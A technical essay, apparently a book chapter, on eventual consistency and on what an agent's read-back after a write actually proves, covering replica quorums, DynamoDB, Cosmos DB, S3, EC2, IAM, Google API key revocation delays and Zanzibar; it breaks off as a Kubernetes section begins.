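Right after a write, Yammer's system returns old data much less often than LinkedIn's spinning disks, but its rate takes 30 times as long to fall to 0.1% because a small number of its writes are very slow. Half of Yammer's writes finished within 6 milliseconds, while 1% took more than 130. An engineer who sees a few read-backs all succeed on such a system may therefore choose far too short a wait.

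Guaranteeing overlap would have slowed Yammer's reads and writes. At the 99.9th percentile, a read and a write together took 16.4 milliseconds with R = W = 1, but about 230 milliseconds with the fastest settings that guaranteed overlap. Reading two replicas and writing to one took 43.3 milliseconds and cut the wait to 202 milliseconds.

These rates come from simulations based on production delays, and nobody counted the stale reads at either company. The simulations also assume that servers and networks are working normally. Under those conditions, an agent whose model needs several seconds to choose its next tool call would rarely get a stale read in any of the four settings. A script that writes and reads back in one tool call has no such pause. DeCandia and colleagues warn that during an outage, updates may take "an extended period of time" to reach every replica, so a pause of several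 seconds may not be enough.

### Measurements of running services

A customer of a cloud database can't see its replicas, but can measure their lag by having one client write a new value while another reads repeatedly until it appears. Wada and colleagues published early measurements of this kind in 2011, covering several commercial stores. In their experiments with Amazon's SimpleDB, as Golab and colleagues recount, the new value took at most one second to appear in more than 90% of runs, and more than four seconds in fewer than 1%. Bermbach and Tai evaluated Amazon's S3 storage service the same year. Amazon has since strengthened S3's consistency guarantee, and both studies are now best read as records of how these services behaved at the time.

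Tests of this kind measure how long a new value takes to appear. They can't show what share of ordinary reads are stale, because that depends on how soon people read an item after it changes.

Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2015), in *Existential Consistency*, measured that share from inside Facebook. They studied TAO, which stores users and posts (vertices) and the connections between them, such as friendships and likes (edges). For 12 days in August 2015 they logged the requests to one in every million objects, about 2.7 billion requests. A program then worked out the order in which each object's operations must have happened, and flagged a read if no order could satisfy linearizability. Because the servers' clocks disagreed slightly, the researchers extended each operation's logged time by 35 milliseconds at both ends. This avoided false alarms but made the count a lower bound.

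The program flagged 3,628 of 937 million vertex reads (0.0004%) and 12,731 of 1.8 billion edge reads (0.0007%). Most reads in the trace did not follow a recent write, because only one vertex operation in 450 was a write and three quarters of the vertices had no writes. An agent that reads back its own change always reads soon after a write, so neither percentage should be used as the chance that its read-back is stale.

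The trace contained about 2.1 million vertex writes, and 3,399 of the flagged vertex reads were stale, which is roughly one stale read for every 600 writes. Even this ratio is not the chance that a read-back misses its write, since many writes may have had no read soon afterwards. The pattern of use also matters a great deal. Likes, which people constantly add and read, accounted for about 60% of the edge anomalies.

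Facebook designed TAO so that a read through the same cluster of caches as an earlier write would always reflect that write. Lu and colleagues still found 519 vertex reads that did not, or about one in 1.8 million, and thought cache machine failures were the likely cause. An agent relying on such a guarantee would almost always be right. Shi, Pruett and colleagues later described FlightTracker, a system that gives end users read-your-writes consistency while eventual consistency remains the baseline, in *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook*.

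### What current databases promise

Amazon DynamoDB is a public service and a different system from Dynamo. According to AWS's *Why doesn't my DynamoDB GetItem operation return the latest data*, an ordinary read may fail to find a record that the service has just confirmed as written. Setting the ConsistentRead option prevents this but doubles the cost of the read. The option is unavailable on global secondary indexes, which let clients look up records by a different field. An agent that writes a customer record and then searches for it through such an index can't be sure the result is current, so it should fetch the record from the table itself with ConsistentRead set.

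When a table has copies in several of Amazon's geographical Regions and uses the eventually consistent mode, even ConsistentRead returns the latest version only if the last update happened in the Region that answers the read, according to AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work*. In June 2025, AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025) announced a stronger mode, in which AWS promises that a strongly consistent read returns the latest version from any replica.

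Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB offers five levels of consistency. It keeps four replicas of the data in each region, and a write counts as successful once three of them have it. At the two strongest levels, a read checks two replicas, so at least one must have any write confirmed in that region. At the other three levels, a read checks only one. If the fourth replica is still behind and the database picks replicas at random, a read at the weakest level, eventual consistency, has a 1/4 chance of missing the write. Microsoft warns that such a read may return stale data or no data at all.

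The most popular level, session consistency, also reads one replica but uses a version token to guarantee that a client can read its own writes. The client keeps its tokens in memory, so a restarted client gets only eventual consistency until it writes again. Microsoft allows one client to pass its token to another, so a harness that starts a new process for every tool call can keep the guarantee by passing the token along.

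A consistency level called bounded staleness limits the lag between regions to a number of writes or a length of time that the customer sets. For accounts with several regions, the lowest permitted limits are 100,000 writes and 300 seconds. In principle, an agent that waits longer than the time limit before reading can rule out an out-of-date copy. But Microsoft says that when the lag exceeds the limit, the service slows new writes until the region catches up, so the lag may sometimes be longer than the limit.

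Cassandra leaves more of the choice to its users. *Dynamo*, a page in the current Apache Cassandra documentation, still describes "tunable consistency", in which the guarantee depends on how many replicas each operation waits for. If a write waits for one of three replicas and a later read waits for two, the read can miss the write, because the two sets of replicas may not overlap (R + W = N). The agent needs to know both settings to judge what its read-back proves.

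### What a missing change implies

Suppose that 5% of an agent's writes fail, and that 20% of its read-backs miss a write that succeeded. Nobody else changes the records. Out of 1,000 writes:

- 50 fail, and none of these changes shows up in the read-back
- 950 succeed, and the read-back misses 190 of them

The agent therefore does not see its change 240 times, but the write failed in only 50 of these cases, or about 21%. An agent that takes a missing change as proof of failure would be wrong almost four times out of five, and repeating the write could duplicate an action that had already worked.

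In general, if f is the share of writes that fail and m is the share of successful writes that the read-back misses:

```
chance that the write failed = f / (f + (1 − f) × m)
```

The answer changes quickly with the delay before the read. The next table uses the same 5% failure rate and the miss rates that Bailis and colleagues simulated for LinkedIn's spinning disks.

| Delay before the read-back | Successful writes missed | Chance that a missing change means failure |
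|---|---|---|
| none | 56.1% | 9% |
| 10 ms | 7.5% | 41% |
| 45.5 ms | 0.1% | 98% |

The probability that the write failed depends just as much on what the agent already knows about the write. Setting f to 5% might suit requests whose replies the agent has lost. If the database has confirmed the write, and only one confirmed write in 1,000 fails to take effect, then f is 0.1%. With a 20% miss rate, the probability that the write failed when the change is missing is then only 0.5%.

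Finding good values for f and m is harder than the arithmetic. Facebook's 0.0004%, for example, would make almost every missing change look like a failure, but that figure covers all reads, not just read-backs. A metric in the Azure portal gives Cosmos DB customers a better starting point by estimating how likely reads on their own account are to be current. If other people also change the records, the agent has to add the chance that somebody overwrote its change, which makes failure even less likely.

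### Repeated reads

An agent that doesn't see its change will often read again. How much it learns from the second read depends on whether that read could have returned a different result.

Suppose the 20% miss rate arises because one replica out of five has fallen far behind. If each read goes to a replica picked at random, two reads in a row miss a successful write with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If all the agent's reads go to the same replica, the second read is certain to miss whenever the first did, so the probability stays at 20%. With the same 5% failure rate as before, the chance that the write failed is:

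| Reads in a row without the change | New random replica each time | Same replica each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | 87% | 21% |
| 4 | 97% | 21% |

Real systems often resemble the right-hand column. Facebook's caches, for example, usually handled all of a user's requests in one place, and a program that keeps a connection open may keep using the same server. Different replicas can also be out of date for the same reason, such as a broken link to the data centre that accepted the write. Waiting longer between reads helps if the replica is catching up, but not if it is cut off from updates.

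If the database offers strongly consistent reads, a single one is usually better than repeated ordinary reads. On a DynamoDB table in one Region, it costs the same as two ordinary reads, and those two would still have a 57% chance of failure even in the favourable column. If the strongly consistent read doesn't show the change either, a late copy can't be the explanation.

Switching replicas has a disadvantage of its own, because successive reads can then go backwards. Suppose one of three replicas has the write and each read picks a replica at random. The agent sees its change on the first read and misses it on the second with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Bailis and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that a read returns something older than the same client saw last time:

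```
chance of going backwards = (chance of a miss) ^ (1 + g)
```

Here g is the average number of writes to the item between two reads by that client. For N = 3 and R = W = 1, the chance is 2/3 if nobody writes in between and 4/9 if there is one write on average. The chance falls because reading a newer write also counts as progress. As before, this assumes that writes don't spread after they are confirmed, so it overstates the risk in a healthy system.

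A client that always reads from the same replica won't get older data than it has already seen, as long as that replica stays up, but it gives up the independent evidence that other replicas could provide. An agent that doesn't control the routing can at least keep a record of what it has read. If it has already read back a marker it wrote, it can rule out a failed write even when a later read lacks the marker.

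## "Not found" answers from Amazon S3 and EC2

When an agent reads back an object it has just created or deleted, a "not found" error does not always prove that the creation failed or that the deletion worked. On Amazon's storage service S3, either conclusion could be wrong until December 2020, when Amazon strengthened the service's guarantee. On EC2, which rents out servers, either can still be wrong.

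### How S3 could repeat an old "not found"

S3 stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets. A client uploads an object under a name with a PUT request and downloads it with GET. A HEAD request fetches only the object's description, so a client can check that the object exists without downloading it.

Before December 2020, a GET sent right after a new object was uploaded would normally find it. AWS's *Introduction to Amazon S3*, a guide from that period, gives one exception. If a client sent a HEAD or GET for the name shortly before creating the object, a later GET might not return it.

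The exception came from caching. A cache keeps recent answers so that the system doesn't have to look them up again, and S3 could cache the answer "no such object" like any other, according to Cloudera's *Errors Related to Visible S3A Inconsistency*. The following history was therefore possible:

```
agent    reads report.csv → not found (a cache keeps this answer)
agent    creates report.csv → success
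agent    reads report.csv → not found         allowed before December 2020
```

Without the first read, there would have been no old "not found" answer to repeat. Cloudera therefore lists "create, then check" as consistent and "check, create, check" as possibly inconsistent.

Checking first is usually good practice, because a PUT to an existing name replaces whatever is there. But the check could cause a false "not found" when the agent read the file back after writing it, whereas the answer was reliable if the agent had written without checking. The agent could avoid both problems by choosing a fresh random name, which nobody would have used or looked up before. It also needed to know whether its upload tool checked for an existing file automatically, since that could cause the same error.

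The sources differ on where S3 kept the old answer. Apache Hadoop's *S3Guard*, which documents a retired add-on for working around these problems, places it in the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021) doesn't discuss this case, but traces most of S3's eventual consistency to a cache of object descriptions. In rare cases, a write went through one part of that cache and a later read went through another. A client could not tell from the error which component had produced it or how old the answer was.

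S3 guaranteed only eventual consistency for deletions. A read could return an object that the agent had just deleted, and even after one server returned "not found", another could still return the object a moment later.

### Objects missing from a list

An agent can also look for a new object by listing the bucket. This was less reliable than requesting the object by name, because S3 updated the index behind its lists separately. Cloudera warns that a new file could be missing from a list even though a direct request found it, and that a deleted file could still appear.

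An incomplete list is harder to notice than a "not found" error because it looks like any other list. *S3mper* (Weeks, 2014) describes this problem at Netflix, where one data-processing job would write files to S3 and the next would list them and process whatever it found. If the list was incomplete, the second job processed only part of the data without reporting an error. When only a few files were missing, the results still looked convincing.

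Netflix's remedy, s3mper, kept a second record of recently written files in DynamoDB, which allowed consistent reads, and compared each S3 listing with it. If files were missing from the listing, s3mper could wait and list again, and it notified the job's owner if they still hadn't appeared by the time limit. After s3mper had been in production for a few months, Weeks reported that incomplete listings were a tiny fraction of all S3 operations, and that in many cases the missing files appeared within a few minutes.

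An agent can do the same if its harness keeps the names of the objects it has created. Without such a record, the agent can't tell an incomplete list from a complete one. The record can also be wrong. If a program outside Netflix's data-processing system deleted a file, s3mper would keep waiting for it.

### What S3 has guaranteed since December 2020

AWS announced the stronger guarantee on December 1, 2020, in *Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications*. It applies to new and existing objects in every Region, and to list operations, tags, access control lists and object metadata (AWS's *Amazon S3 Update*). According to the current user guide, AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, any GET or LIST that starts after the client receives a success reply to a PUT will reflect that PUT.

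S3 still uses a cache. Amazon added a component called a witness, which receives a notification each time an object changes. Before the cache answers a read, it checks with the witness whether its copy is out of date. If so, it discards the copy and fetches the current one from the underlying store. All Things Distributed adds that engineers verified the design with mathematical proofs and automated model checking, and that this took more work than building it.

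If an agent now gets a success reply from S3 and then "not found", it can rule out a late copy. Perhaps somebody deleted the object, or a rule that expires old files did, or the agent asked for the wrong name or bucket. The guarantee has several limits, though:

- It starts with the success reply, so it doesn't cover an upload that timed out.
- S3 doesn't lock objects. If two clients upload to the same name at the same time, the request with the later timestamp wins, so an agent can get a success reply and then read somebody else's data.
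- Each update covers one object. An agent that replaces a data file and then its index can't make both changes at once, and a reader may get the new file with the old index.
- Buckets and their settings are still eventually consistent. A deleted bucket may stay in the list of buckets for a while.

The last limit also affects versioning, a setting that makes S3 keep old copies of objects when clients overwrite or delete them. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes between first turning it on and writing to the bucket. An agent that turns on versioning so it can undo its next change should wait that long before making the change.

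Guides that describe S3's old behaviour, including Cloudera's, are still online. An agent that relies on one will treat a "not found" from S3 as possibly stale, which it no longer can be, and may keep waiting for an object that somebody has deleted.

### Failed DNS lookups in Kubernetes

Other systems still store "not found" answers. Kubernetes runs programs in units called Pods, and some Pods have fixed names that other programs can look up through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* warns that a lookup may fail even after the Pod is running. This can happen if somebody looked up the name before the Pod existed, because DNS servers normally store and reuse the results of failed lookups.

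The earlier lookup may have come from another client. For example, a web server may try to reach a database before an agent has started it. When the agent then starts the database and looks up its name, it can get the stored failure from the web server's lookup, even though the agent's own log contains no earlier lookup.

The Kubernetes documentation recommends querying the Kubernetes API directly instead of using DNS, or shortening the time the DNS server caches answers. CoreDNS, the DNS server it mentions, currently caches them for 30 seconds. An agent that waits longer than that before looking again can rule out an old answer from CoreDNS, though the machine making the lookup may have its own cache. The API shows whether the Pod exists, but not whether the web server can find it by name yet. An agent asked to make the database reachable needs to check both.

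### Creating a second server on EC2

When a client requests a new EC2 instance (a virtual server), the reply includes its ID. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a request made with that ID soon afterwards may return the error `InvalidInstanceID.NotFound`, and that this does not mean the instance doesn't exist.

An agent that treats the error as proof of failure may do the following:

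```
agent    requests a server → success, ID i-0a1
agent    looks up i-0a1 → not found
agent    requests a server again → success, ID i-0b2
```

There are now two servers, and the owner pays for both. The agent already had good evidence that the first request had not failed, because EC2 had accepted it and assigned an ID. The lookup result could mean either that the record of i-0a1 had not yet spread through EC2 or that somebody had already removed the server. The agent should have kept looking up the same ID. If it had lost the first reply, it would have had no ID to look up. It could then have repeated the request safely only with an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a service from carrying out the same request twice.

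Conventional software has run into this error for years. In GitHub's *AWS/EC2 Instance does not exist when Packer attempts to tag it* (2014), users described how Packer, a tool that builds machine images, launched an instance and then failed to label it because EC2 reported that it did not exist. Bentley's *InvalidInstanceID.NotFound* reports the same error from Juju, a deployment tool. In January 2022, the installer for Red Hat's OpenShift platform created a virtual network and then stopped because AWS reported that the network did not exist. The user who reported the failure wrote that the installer "should certainly be able to find what it itself just created". An engineer found the error in about 0.2% of the project's automated test runs over a week, according to Red Hat's *openshift-installer intermittent failure on AWS with Error*.

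The closest parallel to the agent's mistake comes from Terraform, the tool that the OpenShift installer used. Terraform creates cloud resources from a written description and records what it has created. After creating a resource, its AWS plugin typically read the resource back to fill in the details. The same code handled deleted resources by removing them from the record when a read returned "not found". *Implement d.IsNewResource() Checks In Resource Read Functions* (bflad, 2020) explains that a read from an out-of-date copy could therefore make the plugin remove a newly created resource from the record. Terraform detected that the resource was missing from the record and stopped with an error, but the resource still existed. If the user ran Terraform again, it could try to create another one.

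The fix was to treat new and old resources differently. *Retries and Waiters*, a guide from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, tells plugin developers to repeat the read if a new resource seems to be missing, and to remove a seemingly missing resource from the record only if it is not new. This is sensible because a confirmed creation is strong evidence that a new resource exists, whereas somebody may well have deleted one that is months old. An agent can follow the same rule if it records what it creates and when.

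### Reporting a running server as deleted

Suppose the agent now notices that it has two servers and tries to remove the second one, which is only a few seconds old:

```
agent    requests termination of i-0b2 → not found
agent    reports that i-0b2 no longer exists
```

AWS warns against concluding that the instance is gone: "Your instance could still be running." The part of EC2 that handled the request may not yet have had a record of i-0b2, and so could not terminate it. The agent could also have used the wrong ID or sent the request to the wrong Region. In each case the instance keeps running, and nobody is likely to look for it because the agent has reported it gone.

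An agent should therefore look for a record that gives the instance's state as "terminated" rather than rely on a "not found", because the instance may still appear in the next read. A terminated instance can't be started again, so even an old copy of the record is enough if it shows "terminated". If the record shows the instance still running, the agent can safely repeat the termination request, because the request names one particular instance.

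Some resources disappear without showing a "deleted" state. For those, HashiCorp's sample code waits until reads no longer return the resource. A "not found" answer is then the best evidence of deletion available from reading alone, but it's weaker than a "deleted" state, especially if the resource was new and might not have been visible yet.

EC2 also counts terminated servers towards the account's instance limit for a while, so an agent that has just terminated several servers may get the error `InstanceLimitExceeded` when it asks for a new one. The agent can't conclude from this error that the terminations failed.

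### Polling and time limits

Polling means repeating a read until the expected result appears. AWS recommends polling an instance's description before changing the instance, starting with a wait of a couple of seconds and increasing it to a few minutes. If an agent waits 2 seconds before its first read and doubles the wait each time, it reads 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 seconds after the creation. With a constant 2-second wait, it would need 63 reads to cover the same time. Increasing the wait lets the agent detect a fast change soon after it happens and puts little load on the service when a change is slow, but the agent may notice a slow change late. For example, it wouldn't notice an instance that becomes visible after 63 seconds until the read at 126 seconds.

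When the new instance appears under the ID that EC2 assigned, the agent can conclude that EC2 created it and that the part of the system that answered has a record of it. Other parts may not have a record yet. If the agent immediately tries to attach a disk, the request may reach one of those parts and fail with "not found". This is why AWS advises waiting between commands "even if a Describe command returns an accurate response". Terraform's polling functions can require the expected result several times in a row, which helps mainly when the reads reach different servers.

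If the instance never appears, the agent has to stop checking at some point. Whether it can then conclude anything depends on whether the service guarantees a maximum delay, B. Any read that starts more than B seconds after the success reply must reflect the write, so if such a read still doesn't find the object, a late copy can't be the explanation. For objects in S3, B is now zero. AWS gives no B for EC2, so the instance may still exist however long the agent has waited.

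Published waiting times are usually estimates. HashiCorp suggests a limit of two minutes for most retries and five at most. It bases its standard limit for permission errors on years of experience with Amazon's services. For Amazon's key management service, which stores encryption keys, AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says the delay is usually less than a few seconds but can reach several minutes. A two-minute limit could therefore run out while a new key exists but is still spreading. For the old S3, Cloudera's *Accessing Cloud Data* described delays of "ten seconds or more", sometimes much more, and gave no time by which the data had to be consistent.

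Polling is better than a single fixed wait. Weeks points out that a fixed wait delays work when the data is already there and still misses data that arrives later. Polling avoids the unnecessary delay but can still miss late data, so if the time limit runs out, the agent should conclude that the result is "unknown". It could report, "EC2 accepted the request and returned the ID i-0a1, but lookups over the next five minutes did not find it." The user then knows which server to look for and that launching another might create a duplicate.

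To conclude that the creation failed, the agent needs positive evidence, such as a status of "failed". Terraform's polling functions support this by letting plugin authors list which states mean "keep waiting" and which mean "done". Any other state immediately ends the wait with an error. If Terraform has lost track of a resource, HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* advises users to confirm that it exists and add it back to the record. If the resource isn't critical, they can instead delete it and then create a replacement. On EC2, an agent following this advice should wait until the original shows as "terminated" before requesting the replacement.

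## Deleted credentials that still work

Suppose an agent removes a contractor's permission to open some files, then reads the permission record and finds the entry gone. The contractor may still be able to open the files, even if the record is up to date. In many cloud services, the machines that check requests use their own copies of the permissions, and reading the record doesn't show whether those copies have changed.

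### How AWS stores and enforces permissions

A service's control plane stores its configuration, and its data plane acts on that configuration when serving requests. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the terms come from networking, where a router's data plane moves packets according to rules set elsewhere. The control plane handles requests to read, describe and list resources as well as requests to create, update and delete them. An agent that reads back a setting it has changed therefore sees the state of the control plane.

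AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) checks every request that customers make to AWS. A single control plane in Northern Virginia serves all the commercial Regions and sends each change to a separate data plane in every Region. AWS describes the data plane as "essentially a read-only replica" of the configuration. If a program in Ireland requests a file, the data plane in Ireland uses its own copy to allow or deny the request.

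Reads from the control plane reflect earlier changes immediately, according to AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*. The data plane is eventually consistent, with a delay that "can be several seconds or longer". This makes the following history possible:

```
agent        removes the contractor's permission → success
agent        reads the policy → permission gone       (correct)
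contractor   opens a file → allowed                   (decided from an older copy)
```

The agent's read returned the latest state of the record, so it isn't stale. Linearizability wouldn't help, because it would cover only operations on the record, and the contractor's request doesn't read or write it. Reading again wouldn't help either, because the agent gets the same correct answer before and after the change reaches Ireland.

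AWS accepts this delay because almost everything its customers do depends on IAM. The permission check handled a couple of thousand requests a second in 2011 and more than half a billion by 2023. If each request had to wait for an answer from Virginia, a network fault there could stop customers' programs all over the world. AWS's *Static stability* gives the general principle that when a control plane fails, the data plane keeps working with the state it already has. That state may include permissions the owner has already removed.

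In December 2023 a fault in IAM made the delay much longer. According to AWS's status messages, preserved in *Outage in AWS* (2023) by the outage tracker IsDown, existing users and permissions were working normally, but changes submitted after 5:27 p.m. Pacific time were not reaching 16 Regions. AWS was still investigating at 6:57 p.m. If an agent had removed a permission at 5:30 p.m., the old permission would probably have remained in force for well over an hour.

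New permissions can also take effect late. *AWS Roles, AWS Lambda and eventual consistency* describes a script that created a role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) for Lambda, AWS's service for running code. The script used an AWS command that waits until a role exists, but Lambda still couldn't use the role. Adding a ten-second pause solved the problem. An error message revealed that delay, but the late removal of a permission produces no error, because the contractor's requests keep succeeding and the agent doesn't see them.

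AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has propagated before production systems depend on it, but doesn't explain how. An agent can sometimes avoid the wait by restricting the credentials instead of changing the stored policy. When a program takes on a role, it can supply a session policy, and its temporary credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy permit. This works immediately because the role's own policy has already reached the data plane. An agent can use a session policy to give a helper program read-only access and test the restriction at once, but not to withdraw credentials that somebody already holds.

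### Google Cloud's published delays

Google Cloud also treats permission changes as eventually consistent. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives these estimates:

| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a policy that allows or denies access | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Add or remove a member of a group | several minutes | hours or longer |
| Add or remove a member of a group inside another group | several minutes | hours or longer |

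Because of the words "or longer", none of these figures is a guaranteed maximum, so even after seven minutes an agent can't rule out that some server is still using the old policy.

Google Cloud adds that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to have an effect than adding someone. An agent that measures the delay by adding a test account to a group and timing how soon the account gains access would therefore tend to underestimate how long a removal takes.

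The estimates can also help an agent choose a method. If it has to cut off one member of a group quickly, it can remove the person from the group and also add a policy that denies them access, which typically takes effect in two minutes.

### How long deleted Google API keys kept working

An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key links a request to a project for billing but doesn't identify a person or account, so IAM can't check whether the caller has permission. An agent therefore can't assume that the delays Google publishes for IAM changes also apply to API keys.

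To delete a Google Cloud API key, an agent sends a request that starts a long-running operation, and polls the operation until it returns `"done": true`. The result includes the time of the deletion. The key stays on a list of deleted keys for 30 days so the owner can restore it. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* states that a key marked as deleted "can't be used". An agent that followed every step would have a completed operation, an accurate record and Google's documentation as evidence that the key no longer worked.

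In May, Leon (2026) reported in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that deleted keys could keep working for more than 20 minutes. An agent that concludes a deleted key no longer works could be wrong for that long. Joe Leon works for Aikido Security, which sells security products and so benefits from attention to such problems, but the test is simple and other Google Cloud customers could repeat it.

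Aikido ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each trial, it created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second with the deleted key until none had succeeded for several minutes. The time from the deletion to the last successful request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. A few weeks later, it did a spot check to try to rule out a temporary network problem.

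One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon's explanation is that some of Google's servers reject a deleted key within seconds while others keep accepting it, so the result depends on which server handles the request.

Success rates also varied by location. In five more trials, Aikido sent requests at the same time from virtual machines in three of Google's regions. In the first of these, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded during the first minute, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% from each of the first two regions and 22% from Southeast Asia. Leon could not determine the cause from outside Google, and notes that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily reach servers in Singapore. An agent running the same check from Southeast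 Asia would still have been more likely to get a refusal and think the key no longer worked.

Keys for Google's Gemini models, its BigQuery database and its Maps service all showed the delay. Other types of credential stopped working much sooner:

| Credential | Time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Standard Google API key | about 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | about 1 minute |
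| Google service account key | about 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | about 4 seconds |

The AWS figure comes from earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, which Leon cites.

Ten trials are too few to establish a maximum. If the next deletion behaves like the ten in the test, the chance that it takes longer than all of them is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Leon also acknowledges that sending requests more often might have revealed later successes. The article recommends treating deleting a key as a 30-minute operation. That leaves some margin over the longest delay in the test, but Google has not promised that 30 minutes is enough.

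Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood it, Google considered the delay a known property of the system rather than a security issue. Leon replies that Google's other credentials stop working within a minute at the same scale, which suggests a faster design is possible. On May 22, 2026, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its highest priority. Google does not appear to have publicly announced a completed fix.

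At the time of the test, Google's deletion dialog told users that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". An agent that believed this could not have discovered the mistake from the record. It could have avoided a false report by reporting only that Google had marked the key as deleted at a certain time and that the agent had not checked whether any servers still accepted it.

### Does trying the key settle the matter?

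An agent can test whether a deletion has taken effect by sending a harmless request with the deleted key. A successful request proves that the key still worked when the server accepted it. A refusal is much weaker evidence that the key no longer works, because it may show only that one server has received the change.

Suppose that a share a of the servers still accept the key, and that each of n attempts reaches a server picked at random. Then:

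```
chance that every attempt fails = (1 − a)^n
```

If a tenth of the servers still accept the key, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of missing a live key in this way is:

| Servers that still accept the key | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
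| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

In the trial where only 5% of requests succeeded after one minute, ten attempts at that point would all have failed about 60% of the time. An agent that stopped after those attempts would probably have reported that the key no longer worked, when it could have kept working for several more minutes or longer.

Aikido's stopping rule was much stricter. It required five minutes without a success, which at four requests a second means 1,200 refusals in a row. If 1% of the servers still accepted the key, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 100,000.

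As with repeated reads of a database, ten refusals from the same server are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Attempts from a single place may also miss servers that handle requests from elsewhere, as the results from Southeast Asia suggest.

A refusal can also have nothing to do with the deletion. For example, Google lets owners restrict a key to particular websites or internet addresses, so a key that works on a company's web server may always fail on the agent's machine. The agent can check for this by making the same request from the same machine before it deletes the key. If that earlier request fails, the agent can't use the test to tell whether the deletion worked.

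Google also graphs a project's traffic by credential, and an agent can read the graph without using the key. If the graph shows successful requests with the key after its deletion, the key was still live at that point. If it shows none, perhaps nobody tried the key. Refused requests don't help, because Google groups those from all deleted keys under the label `apikey:UNKNOWN`, so the agent can't tell which key they used.

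The rules for some credentials don't allow an agent to test whether they still work after deletion. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program access a user's account on another service by presenting a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out how a program can ask the service to cancel a token. According to its final draft, a cancellation may reach some servers before others, but programs "must not try to use the token" once they have received a success reply. An agent that follows the standard therefore can't check whether the token still works, and the success reply shows only that the service processed the request (API Evangelist, 2026).

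API Evangelist also discusses tokens that contain their own permissions, expiry time and issuer's signature. A server that checks only the token itself will accept it until it expires, even if the owner has disabled the account. Waiting for the change to spread doesn't help, because that server never checks the account's status. But the expiry time gives the agent a definite limit, which Google's estimates don't. If a token expires at noon, the agent can conclude that no server that checks the expiry time will accept it after noon, apart from small differences between the servers' clocks.

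### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Another approach is to let servers use old copies of the permissions, but only when the copies are recent enough for the request. Google does this in Zanzibar, which checks permissions for services including Drive, Photos and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, explain that they wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. One of their examples goes like this:

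1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a document.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new text to the document.
3. Bob opens the document, and a server that still has the old list shows Bob the new text.

Checking every request against the latest permissions would prevent this. But Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in more than 30 places around the world, and Pang and colleagues explain that coordinating them would make checks slow and sometimes impossible. Zanzibar instead uses a version token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp.

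Suppose Alice removes Bob at time 100, and Charlie saves the new text at time 105. Before saving it, the document service checks with Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar evaluates this check against the latest state and returns a zookie for time 105, which the service stores with the new text in a single write. When Bob opens the document, the service sends this zookie with its access check. Zanzibar may evaluate that check against any state at least as recent as 105, all of which include Bob's removal. If the nearest copy of the data goes only as far as 98, Zanzibar has to fetch newer data from elsewhere.

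This only works if the timestamps reflect the order of events. Charlie's edit must get a later timestamp than Bob's removal even if Alice asked for the edit by phone and no computer recorded the connection. Spanner, the Google database that holds Zanzibar's data, guarantees this.

The order of changes also matters in the Zanzibar paper's other example. Alice removes Bob from a folder, and then Charlie moves new documents into it, which take their permissions from the folder. If a server applied the second change without the first, Bob could see the new documents. Zanzibar prevents this by running each check on a single snapshot of all the permissions. A snapshot from before the move doesn't yet give the folder's readers access to the documents, and one from after it already includes Bob's removal, so Bob can't see the documents in either case.

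Most checks don't need very recent data. Pang and colleagues report that checks with zookies more than 10 seconds old outnumbered those with newer ones by about 100 to 1. Zanzibar could usually answer the checks with older zookies from data in the same region, and half of them took about 3 milliseconds or less even at the busiest times.

Zanzibar doesn't make every removal take effect immediately. Text that was in the document before time 100 has an older zookie, so a server may still use permissions from when Bob had access. This is a smaller problem, since Bob could have read that text before the removal. Zookies also might not have stopped the deleted Google API keys from working, because a request may concern data that hasn't changed since the deletion.

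An agent that removes Bob also gets a zookie in reply. If it sends this zookie with a permission check and Zanzibar returns that Bob has no access, the agent can conclude that its change had the intended effect on the permissions. It can't conclude that every service will refuse Bob's next request, because those services may send an older zookie or none.

A permission check is also more informative than reading back the list of viewers. In Zanzibar, a service can set a rule that everyone who owns a document may also view it, but reading the viewer list returns only the entries stored there. If Bob is also an owner, the agent can remove him from the viewer list and confirm that the latest version omits him, but he can still open the document. A permission check applies the rule, so it would show that Bob still has access.

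## Kubernetes controllers acting on an old view of the cluster

Zanzibar's zookies limit how old the data behind a permission check can be. Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers, needed a similar limit for programs that read a cluster's state and then change it. Its developers have worked on the problem since 2018.

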